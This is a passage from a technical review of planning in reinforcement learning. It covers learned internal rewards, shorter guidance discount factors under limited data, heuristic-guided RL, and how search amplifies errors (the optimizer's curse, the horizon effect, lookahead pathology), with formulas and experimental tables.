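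Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in Marble Maze, a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earns 1, and falling into a pit sends the planner back to the start. Each move has a 20% chance of going sideways. Sparse Sampling drew two next states per action and searched one to four steps deep. UCT sampled 100 paths of up to 15 steps. In the UCT tests, they made every move succeed so that random outcomes could not explain its errors.

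With Sparse Sampling, learned rewards beat learned leaf heuristics at every depth and came close to optimal behaviour. Deeper search helped when the planner used only the evaluation reward, but hurt when it had the exact optimal values at its leaves. In that case, one step of lookahead did better than three, because a deeper tree puts more noisy calculations between the decision and the accurate leaf values. UCT showed the same pattern at depths 5 and 15. At depth 5, a learned leaf heuristic also did better than the exact values, so exact values aren't always the best ones to give an imperfect planner.

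Each learned reward in these experiments was a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and next state. In a maze of 25 squares, such a table can store the right move for every square. The results show that a reward can repair errors inside the tree, but they are weaker evidence that a simple reward could do so in a large problem.

### Learning the internal reward

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed policy gradient for reward design, the method used to produce the Marble Maze results. A planner turns a reward into behaviour, so a learning algorithm can adjust the numbers in the reward just as it would adjust the numbers in a policy.

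Let the internal reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$. The planner uses it to compute a score $Q(a;\theta)$ for each action, then chooses at random with probabilities that favour high scores:

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b;\theta)}}$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the top-scoring action more likely. The effect of the weights on the chosen action's log-probability is

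$$\nabla_\theta \log \mu(a) = \tau\left[\nabla_\theta Q(a;\theta) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b;\theta)\right]$$

For a weighted sum, $\nabla_\theta Q(a;\theta)$ is the discounted amount of each feature that the planner expects to collect if it starts with $a$ and then follows its best plan. The bracket compares this with the average over all actions. The planner can compute these amounts alongside the scores, since both come from the same lookahead.

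After each action the algorithm makes two updates:

$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta \log \mu(a), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r_E\, z$$

Here $r_E$ is the evaluation reward that followed, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $z$ is a record of recent choices that fades at a rate set by $\beta$. If worms tend to follow choices that the recency bonus favoured, the weight on that bonus rises. The planner maximises the internal reward at every step, while the updates change that reward to increase the evaluation reward. Sorg and colleagues prove that a version of this method with a small penalty on large weights converges to a stable point, typically a local optimum, if the model is fixed and some technical conditions hold.

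One test of the method used a world where an agent foraged for worms and its moves sometimes failed. Planners that looked 6 steps ahead gained nothing, since they could already reach any worm. With a separate reward for every observation and action, planners at every depth below 6 approached optimal performance. With a compact reward based on recency, planners at depths 3 to 5 approached it faster, but those at depths below 3 never did.

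They then gave the planner a wrong model, in which the walls between the corridors were missing. It still reached optimal performance at every depth tested, but learning took more than ten times as long. The planner with depth 0, which doesn't use the model at all, learned fastest. A theorem in the same work explains why the wrong model didn't prevent success. Take any desired scores $C(s,a)$ and set the internal reward to

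$$R_I(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} C(s',a')$$

where $\hat T$ is the planner's model. Planning then adds back exactly what the second term subtracts, and the result is $C$, however bad the model is. A flexible enough reward can therefore produce any policy.

This weakens the argument for planning with such a reward. A reward that has to cancel out the model's predictions is really a stored policy, and lookahead only slows down learning. Planning contributes more when the model is good. The same work tested this on Acrobot, a two-link robot arm that has to swing its tip above a line. With a correct model and a learned 13-feature reward, a planner that looked six steps ahead did better than one that didn't look ahead.

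### Paying for the search

Finding a good reward takes computing time that the planner could have spent looking further ahead. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two claims. Weak mitigation means that a better internal reward exists, however long it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that a planner does better by spending part of a fixed time budget on learning its reward than by spending all of it on pursuing the evaluation reward.

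A test of strong mitigation compared planners with the same computing time per decision. In a 5-by-3 foraging world, learning the reward was better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, the planner did better with the evaluation reward and deeper search, and at 11 steps of lookahead it acted optimally. In a larger world, with UCT and a correct model, the switch came at about 8 milliseconds. The exact times depend on the computer, but the pattern fits the conjecture about unbounded agents, since the benefit of learning a reward disappears as the planner gets more computing time.

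The board game Othello was a harder test because the standard 8-by-8 board has roughly $10^{28}$ states. The learned reward gave each square a weight, which was added or subtracted depending on the colour of the piece there. Learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search setting. Planners that learned their reward still scored higher than planners that didn't when both had the same computing time. The planners learned and played against one fixed opponent, so some of the gain may come from rewards that suit that opponent.

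In a simulated taxi task, no single reward helped much, so Bratman and colleagues had the system learn which reward to use in each state. This worked when the planner had a correct model and little time. The system did poorly when the planner also had to learn its model, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing while the system was learning which rewards worked.

### Overfitting to the task and the planner

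The solution to the optimal reward problem is the internal reward that earns the most evaluation reward for one planner in one environment. That reward may exploit quirks of the planner or the environment and do badly when conditions change. In Sorg's fishing example, the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps punishes eating fish. If the same system ran for 50,000 steps, that reward would keep it eating worms long after fishing had become worthwhile. The best reward also depended on how often the system acted at random. More random actions made it more likely to eat its bait on the way to the fish, so a reward that favored eating worms remained the best choice for longer lifetimes.

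Designers who adjust rewards by hand run the same risk. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found, in computational experiments and in observations of experts designing rewards, that rewards can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in isolation, although a learning algorithm maximises total reward over time. The reward that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles had this fault.

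Sorg and colleagues ran a small test of whether a tuned reward carries over to another environment. In the Dark Room world, the planner can't tell two neighbouring squares apart. With the evaluation reward, it keeps going in and out on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the Windy world, a fan nearly always blows the planner back from one square, but its model doesn't account for how the wind depends on where the worm is. In both worlds, the internal rewards combined a reward for eating, a penalty for places where the model had predicted badly and a small bonus for rarely tried actions.

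| Internal reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best in Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best in Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best planner that avoids the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward kept nearly all of its advantage in the other world, and so did a version with rounded weights. But the two worlds are very similar, since in both the solution was to walk around a place that the model predicted badly. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the rewards would work in other environments. Because the planner was the same in both worlds, the test doesn't show whether they would work with a different one.

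Another safeguard is to choose the reward for its average performance over many environments. Singh and colleagues did this with a learner searching for food in two boxes, which could be in any two of a grid's four corners. The rewards they tried could depend on whether the boxes were open but not on the learner's location, so they couldn't encode a route. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward still made opening a box slightly better than leaving it closed, so the learner practised finding and opening the boxes before the food arrived. This preference for open boxes was useful in all six layouts, and the learner worked out how to reach the boxes in each one. Singh and colleagues evaluated the rewards on the same six layouts they used to choose them, so the experiment doesn't test new kinds of environment.

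Automatic methods can readjust the reward when the task or the learner changes. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from a designer's suggested bonus and learns how much weight to give it. An inner process trains a policy on a blend of the evaluation reward, the bonus and a learned correction. An outer process adjusts the blend to raise the evaluation reward that the resulting policy earns. The outer process also adjusts the discount factor and penalises high values, which favours rewards that guide the learner without requiring it to weigh distant consequences.

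They tested this on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart and the maximum score is 500. When the bonus rewarded the actions of a bad policy, adding it to the evaluation reward gave a score of 9.04, while the learned blend scored 475.5. When the bonus rewarded the actions of a good policy, addition scored 498.9 and the blend 487.2, so protecting against a bad bonus lowered the score only slightly when the bonus was good. In a grid world with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, the method learned to penalise entering the centre. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removes the human from the process with a method in which the learner designs its own reward as it learns, using exploration bonuses.

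These methods only partly answer the objection. They replace the designer's trial and error and can adapt to a new learner, but they still tune the reward to whatever environment they train in. They also score every candidate with the evaluation reward, so if that reward leaves out something the designer cares about, the outer process won't select for it.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes a system that learns how to plan without a separate internal reward. Before each real action, the system takes 19 imagined steps in a learned world model, and it learns which futures to explore. It receives the predicted returns of those futures, but only the real reward trains its imagined and real actions, so it gets no reward for finding errors in its model that make an imagined future look good. The system solved 94.5% of levels in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets,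 compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the imagined steps.

Thinker can work without a special reward partly because it can change how it searches, whereas Sorg and colleagues had to correct a given search procedure through the reward. Chung and colleagues tried adding a planning reward for finding imagined futures with high predicted returns, but it only slightly sped up early learning.

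## Planning over a shorter horizon than the score covers

A planner can also keep the evaluation reward but give less weight to the future than the score does. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the guidance discount factor, $\gamma$, which the planner uses, from the evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{eval}$, which is used to score its behaviour. (The first section calls these $\gamma_I$ and $\gamma_E$.) By a common rule of thumb, a discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. Engineers have long used a smaller $\gamma$ to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues showed that it can also raise the score when the planner's model comes from limited data, even if computing time is unlimited.

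### With an exact model, a shorter horizon only loses

If the model is exact and the search is perfect, planning with $\gamma_{eval}$ gives the best possible policy, so a smaller $\gamma$ can at most tie. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a two-step example. Going left earns 0.5 and then another 0.5, while going right earns nothing and then 2. The score is the undiscounted sum, which is 1 for left and 2 for right. The planner values left at $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$ and right at $2\gamma$, so it goes left whenever $\gamma$ is below 1/3. In their grid world, each step gives a reward of −1, except that steps in a puddle in the middle give −0.5. The best route to the goal totals −6.5, but an agent with $\gamma$ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and ends up with −11.

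Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which a longer horizon brings no further gain. In the two-step example it is 1/3, so a planner with $\gamma = 0.5$ loses nothing. Below the threshold, the loss depends on the structure of the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari derived upper bounds on this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. One bound depends on how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next states. If actions don't change these probabilities, the planner can't influence its future and loses nothing by looking only at the immediate reward.

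Tessler and Mannor also proved that a different internal reward can remove the loss. For any two discount factors, there is a reward whose optimal policy under the first is also optimal for the original reward under the second. In general, this reward has to depend on the time step as well as the state. They learned such a reward from recorded episodes by comparing two at a time and training it so that the episode with the higher real total also had the higher discounted sum. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned reward improved performance at discount factors up to 0.99. Above that, learning became unstable and the new reward didn't help.

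### Why limited data changes the answer

Suppose the planner must estimate the transition probabilities by trying each action in each state $n$ times and counting the results. Errors in these estimates matter more the further it looks ahead. For example, if an action leads either to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to a room that gives none, and the estimated chance of reaching the rewarding room is 0.1 too high, the planner overestimates the action's value by $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This error is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, two actions can differ by at most 1 in immediate reward, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ sampling error can outweigh any immediate advantage.

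Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, the problem of choosing from too many candidates with too little data. For a fixed reward $R$, $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$ is the set of policies that are optimal at discount factor $\gamma$ for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$, the set contains a single policy, which always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). As $\gamma$ rises, the set can gain members but never loses any. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

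The proof that the set never loses a member works by slowing a world down. If a policy is optimal in some world at $\gamma = 0.9$, that world can be changed so that at every step the state stays the same with probability 10/11. A planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ ranks all policies in the slowed world exactly as a planner with $\gamma = 0.9$ ranks them in the original, because its longer horizon makes up for the delays. The policy is therefore optimal in the slowed world at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it stays in the set.

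A short-horizon planner thus chooses among few policies, and misleading data can only move it from one of these to another. But the best policy may not be among them. The theorem doesn't show whether the set grows gradually with $\gamma$ or jumps at some value, and a jump would make $\gamma$ a poor way to control the set's size. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked this by drawing random transition probabilities and counting the different optimal policies. The count grew gradually, and the curve they fitted to it rises from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to about 20 at 0.99. It stays far below 256 because the theorem's count also includes policies that are optimal only in specially constructed worlds.

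### The bound on planning loss

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{planning loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{max}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\,|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|\,|S|\,|A|\,/\,\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward and no reward is negative. The left-hand term is the cost of the shorter horizon. It equals $R_{max}$ times the difference between $1/(1-\gamma_{eval})$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most reward that the lower discount factor can hide from the planner. It falls to zero when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{eval}$.

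The right-hand term is the loss from using an estimated model. It shrinks as $n$ grows and rises with $\gamma$, partly through the number of policies but mostly through the factor $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. One power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the next state can be worth up to $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, which magnifies any error in its probability. The other appears because the error recurs at every step of the horizon. The 2 allows for the planner both overrating its chosen policy and underrating the best one. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar pattern for learned neural models, where a small error in each predicted step can produce an error in the predicted return that grows with the square of the horizon.

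The table gives the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, $\gamma_{eval} = 0.99$ and 95% confidence, with 100,000 samples of each action in each state. Each row counts all 1,024 policies, which can only make the bound larger.

| $\gamma$ | Cost of the shorter horizon | $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Cost of the estimated model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 | 1.7 | 92 |
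| 0.967 | 70 | 1,837 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 | 165 | 165 |

No policy can earn more than 100 here, so the bound of 165 rules nothing out, and even in the best row it allows a loss of 85% of the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the shorter horizon alone adds 90 to the bound, because the bound assumes the worst about everything the planner neglects. The bound is useless for predicting the loss at any realistic amount of data, but it does explain the trade-off. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor multiplying the estimation error from 20,000 to 200, and more data moves the best $\gamma$ back towards 0.99.

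The count of policies only makes sense if the planner knows the rewards. If the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every $\gamma$. Jiang and colleagues therefore proved another bound for planners that also estimate the rewards. It uses a measure of how easily the policies' values can fit random noise. They didn't prove that this measure rises with $\gamma$, but it did in their experiments.

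### Random problems

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and had a random average reward between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. The planner received 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of 10 random actions each, an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per action and state. It built a model from these runs and solved the model exactly with each of 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of data for every problem and number of runs.

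The best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data, but its average never went above about 0.65, a horizon of roughly 3 steps, while the score covers 100 steps. The best $\gamma$ also rose with data within nearly all individual problems, so the relationship isn't just an effect of averaging. Arumugam and colleagues later replicated the result.

These problems suit a short horizon. Every action has a reward, and half the states can be reached in one step from any state, so a planner rarely has to give up much immediate reward for a later one. In a maze whose only reward is at the exit, a planner with a horizon of 3 steps would learn nothing from most of its lookahead. The effect should have the same direction in other problems with estimated models, though the value 0.65 should not carry over.

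The benefit of a lower discount factor depends on more than the amount of data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the world mixed slowly, meaning that it took many steps for the starting point to stop mattering. When mixing is slow, a small sample represents less of the state space, so estimates from it vary more.

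The designer doesn't know the best $\gamma$ and has to choose it from the same data. Jiang and colleagues tried 3-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts, plans with a model built from two of them and scores the resulting policy in a model built from the third. Its loss was close to that of the best fixed $\gamma$ for every amount of data they tested. A known weakness of the method is that a model built from a small validation set gives biased estimates of a policy's value.

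The same pattern appears when the model is accurate but the planner can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, the sampling planner from earlier sections, on RockSample, a standard test problem with hidden information. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth rose as the number of sampled paths increased from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The depths tested went up to only about 20 steps, while episodes lasted hundreds.

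### What a lower discount factor assumes

Planning with a lower discount factor in the estimated model gives the same policy as planning with the full one in a changed model. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the exact change, which is to mix every estimated transition with a jump to a uniformly random state, with weight

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{\gamma_{eval}}$$

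The random jump has the same expected value whatever the planner does, so its value doesn't affect which action the planner chooses. The rest of the future is weighted by $1-\varepsilon$, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/11$, so the planner acts as if each step had a 1 in 11 chance of moving it to a random state.

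Viewed as mixing in random jumps, lowering the discount factor is like adding imaginary observations to the data. With $\varepsilon = 1/11$, it adds one for every ten real observations, so an action that the planner has tried 500 times gets 50 and an action that it has tried 5 times gets half of one. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that this correction is strongest where data are already plentiful. A better correction would be strongest where data are scarce, and they propose methods that adjust each action according to its own data.

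Arumugam and colleagues restricted the planner in a different way, keeping the full discount factor but making the planner assume that some fraction of its own actions would be random. A plan that relies on a long chain of exact moves then scores badly, so the planner has fewer ways to exploit errors in its model. An intermediate fraction worked best, and the best fraction fell as the data grew, much as the best $\gamma$ rose.

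### Replacing the neglected future with a heuristic

A planner with a lower discount factor discards part of the value of later states, however different those states are. If the designer has some idea of which are better, the planner can use that instead. This is the idea behind heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, developed for learners but which applies equally to planners. It changes the reward and the discount factor together:

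$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma_{eval}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \gamma = \lambda\,\gamma_{eval}$$

Here $h$ is a heuristic value, $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The result is the same as stopping the lookahead after each step with probability $1-\lambda$ and collecting the heuristic value of the state reached. At $\lambda = 0$ the lookahead always stops after one step, and at $\lambda = 1$ it never stops, which restores the original problem. If $h = 0$ everywhere, the method is equivalent to using a lower guidance discount. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, keeps the original discount factor, so it preserves the best policy but the learner still has to handle the full horizon.

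Cheng and colleagues split the loss of any policy $\pi$ exactly into two parts, regret and bias. Regret measures how far $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the changed problem, over all the states that $\pi$ visits. A smaller $\lambda$ makes it easier to reduce, because a shorter problem needs less data. Bias is the price of solving the changed problem instead of the original:

$$\text{Bias} = \left[V^*(s_0) - \tilde V^*(s_0)\right] + \frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma_{eval}}{1-\gamma_{eval}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s') - \tilde V^*(s')\right]$$

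$V^*$ and $\tilde V^*$ are the optimal values in the original and changed problems, $s_0$ is the starting state, and the average is over the states that $\pi$ reaches. Bias is zero if $h$ equals $V^*$. Adding the same number to every heuristic value changes neither part, so only the differences between states matter. Small errors in $h$ can still cause a large bias. If $h$ is off by at most $\epsilon$, the bias is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon(1-\lambda\gamma_{eval})^2/(1-\gamma_{eval})^2$, which is about 119 times $\epsilon$ when $\gamma_{eval} = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

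The average in the bias formula grows when $h$ overrates the states that the policy reaches. Cheng and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the heuristic. They call $h$ improvable if, in every state,

$$\max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma_{eval}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\right\} \ge h(s)$$

A heuristic $h$ is improvable if every state has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least the value $h$ gives the current state. Suppose $h$ gives a state 10, but its best action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a heuristic value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, that action is worth only 5.5, so $h$ isn't improvable, and a planner may head for the state because of a value it can never obtain. If $h$ is improvable, it never exceeds $\tilde V^*$, and the average can't add to the loss. The true value function of any policy, even a bad one,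 is improvable.

This reverses the usual advice for search. Classical search algorithms such as A* need a heuristic that never underestimates the remaining reward, so that they don't discard the best path, whereas here it is safer to underestimate. But an improvable heuristic can still mislead the planner if it underrates the states along the best path.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten states. The agent starts in state 3, can step left or right, and stops for good at either end. There are positive rewards in both directions, but the way right includes a step with a reward of -0.2. With the full discount factor of 0.9, the best policy always goes right despite this penalty. Halving the discount factor without adding a heuristic produces a short-sighted policy that doesn't always go right.

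They then compared two heuristics. The bad one was the value function of the short-sighted policy, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it didn't lead to the best policy. The good one was the value function of an agent that moves at random. From the starting state, random moves earn even less than the short-sighted policy, but the random agent's values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the optimal values. With this heuristic, the agent found the best policy at $\lambda = 0.5$ and below. Both heuristics are improvable, since both are value functions of real policies, but the good one puts the states in a more useful order.

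Because the designer can't be sure of having a good heuristic, the method withdraws it over time. In training round $i$, the setting is

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_0 + (1-\lambda_0)\,c\,\tanh(\omega(i-1))$$

where $\omega$ controls the speed and $c$ scales the curve so that it ends at 1. With $\gamma_{eval} = 0.99$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.5$, the heuristic starts with a weight of 0.495 and the guidance discount also starts at 0.495. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 0.95, the weight is down to about 0.05 and the discount is up to 0.94. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent is back on the original problem, so even the bad heuristic in the row of ten states does no lasting harm.

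In simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues added the method to a standard learning algorithm. When a robot arm received −1 per step until it reached its target, the plain algorithm and the version with potential-based shaping both did poorly, while the heuristic-guided version reached the best performance much faster. In four tasks with more frequent rewards, they learned the heuristic from recorded runs. It sped up learning, though only slightly in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. A version that shortened the horizon on the same kind of schedule but used a heuristic of zero did no better than the ordinary algorithm with the same head start from recorded data. So in these tasks the gain came from combining the shorter horizon with the information in the heuristic.

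### Hidden states and outside events

A planner often can't observe everything that matters, which can make its model poor, just as limited data can. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As the number of observations fell, so did the Blackwell discount factor. With only one observation, looking at the immediate reward was enough. A planner that can't tell states apart has less control over where it goes, so it gains less from looking ahead.

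They also trained agents to balance the pole in CartPole with noisy sensors. Without noise, the highest discount factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These results are for agents that respond only to their latest observation, so they don't show that a short horizon is as good as a memory. In the worm-hunting experiments of the previous section, keeping track of the worm's possible locations worked better than any repair to the reward.

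A follow-up paper, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), studies events that affect the planner but that it can't influence, such as patients arriving at a hospital. It proves a bound like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which the loss from planning with an estimated model depends on how wrong the forecast of these events is and how much the events matter. If the forecast is poor but the events hardly change the rewards or the effects of actions, a long horizon is still safe.

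Lefebvre and Durand's main experiment added a bonus zone to CartPole. The cart earned 1.25 per step in the bonus zone, 0.5 in a safe zone in the middle and −0.25 anywhere else. In half of the settings, the bonus zone stayed on one side. In the others, it had a 90% chance of switching sides at every step. The agents planned with a model in which the zone never moved. When that model was correct, higher discount factors did better because the agent would cross the negative-reward stretch to reach the bonus. When the zone kept moving, planning over a long horizon could be disastrous, and agents with a short horizon did better by staying in the middle. No single discount factor suits both cases, so Lefebvre and Durand argue for adapting it to how well the planner can predict from its current state.

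### When a longer horizon is safer

The value estimate at the end of the lookahead is sometimes less accurate than the model's predictions, which weakens the case for a shorter horizon. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely on recorded data, using imagined runs in a learned model. They varied the length of the runs and kept the discount factor fixed. The estimated value of a run's last state tends to be too high for situations the data don't cover, but it counts for less as the run gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight falls from 0.95 after 5 steps to 0.08 after 256.

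Short imagined runs failed in the tests because the agent badly overestimated its future reward, while the successful agents routinely imagined 64 to 512 steps ahead. Across 33 datasets, the method was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on 7. To get these results, the agent had to train several models on the same data and end an imagined run once their predictions disagreed too much, so runs were long only where the models had enough data to agree.

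A planner may fail at distant goals for reasons other than its horizon. In Singh's two-room arena, the planner that used the learned estimate of steps to the goal did equally well at 25 and 100 steps, with the same model as before.

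## How search turns errors in the internal objective into worse plans

A planner carries out the plan with the highest internal score. If the scores contain errors, a plan may score highest because it is good or because an error raised its score. A bigger search compares more plans, so it is more likely to find one whose score is much too high. Chess programs have this problem, and so do language models that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

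### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three plans are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen plan is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

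The overrating grows with the number of plans. Among 10 equally good plans, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and among 256 it is about 2.8 too high. The average overestimate for $n$ plans can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, so the growth soon slows. Going from 256 plans to 1,000 adds only about 0.4.

A planner overrates its choice less when the plans' true values are further apart. If the true values of three plans are 1 apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates it by 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their original simulation. The original gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the overestimate seem to shrink much faster than it does as the gap between plans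 grows.

An overrated plan can still be the best choice. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate out of 10, that estimate averages about 2.2 and the plan's true value averages about 1.1. With 256 plans, the averages are about 4.0 and 2.0. The larger search overestimates its chosen plan by more, but that plan is better on average.

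Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with what the planner knew beforehand. If the true values of such plans have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, an estimate of $x$ becomes

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

In the example just given, this halves every estimate and removes the disappointment. It doesn't change which plan the planner picks, because the correction is the same for every plan.

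More search leads to worse plans when the internal reward has larger errors for plans that are actually worse. Suppose a planner correctly values a familiar plan at 1. It also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar plan, it wrongly prefers that plan 16% of the time. With 10, at least one looks better than the familiar plan 82% of the time, and with 256 this is practically certain. The average true value of the plan it chooses falls from 0.84 to 0.18 and then to 0.

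The Bayesian correction would solve this problem by shrinking the unfamiliar estimates more than the familiar one, but it requires knowing which estimates are unreliable. Learned scorers, including rewards that robots learn from human preferences, are usually least reliable on plans unlike their training examples, and a strong search is likely to find such plans.

### Looking further ahead in games

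In the 1970s Hans Berliner described a related problem in chess programs, the horizon effect, in which a program makes a bad move because it delays a loss until after the last move the program searches. Suppose a program looks six moves ahead, and the opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the sixth. If the program first gives away a pawn that the opponent has to capture, it loses the bishop on the eighth move instead. Its score then counts only the lost pawn, so it gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. Chess programs reduce the effect by searching further wherever captures or checks are still pending.

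A deeper search moves the horizon back, but it can also lead to worse moves. Around 1980 Dana Nau proved that in a large class of games, a program becomes more likely to choose a wrong move as it looks further ahead, even though its evaluation function is just as accurate at the deeper positions. This is now known as lookahead pathology.

Search can make errors worse partly because every level of the tree takes a maximum or minimum over estimates that contain errors. Suppose a player has two moves, both of which lose, and the evaluation function scores a losing position as winning 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the moves looks winning 19% of the time. The next level up combines this less reliable estimate with others like it. Deeper search helps only if something else makes up for the added errors.

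Chess programs have generally played better the deeper they searched, so they usually avoid the pathology Nau found, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Neighbouring chess positions tend to have similar values, whereas in the games Nau first studied, the value of one final position gave no information about the next. If most moves in a good position are good, misjudging one seldom changes the evaluation of the position. The pathology also appears outside two-player games. In the Marble Maze experiments of Sorg and colleagues, a planner that sampled possible futures and had exact values at its leaves did worse when it looked three steps ahead than when it looked one step ahead.

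### An exact search of the wrong objective

When a planner with a faulty objective does badly, an incomplete search is usually another possible explanation. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part*, the study of teaching orders mentioned earlier, rules it out. Its problem is to order the concepts of a computer science course for ten learning targets. Each target has at most 47 states, so an exact planner can find the order that minimizes the internal objective, which is the expected study time according to an internal model of the learner.

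Two of these internal models came from standard methods for tracking what a student knows, Bayesian knowledge tracing and deep knowledge tracing. For each model, the study compared the exact planner with a greedy one that always teaches the concept with the lowest immediate cost. An outside learner model, trained on records of the course, evaluated the resulting teaching orders. The table shows how much longer each order took than the evaluator's best order.

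| Internal model | Internal cost of the exact order | Extra time, greedy order | Extra time, exact order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | lower than greedy on 8 targets, equal on 2 | 0.020% | 0.025% |
| Deep knowledge tracing | lower than greedy on 8 targets, equal on 2 | 0.005% | 0.018% |

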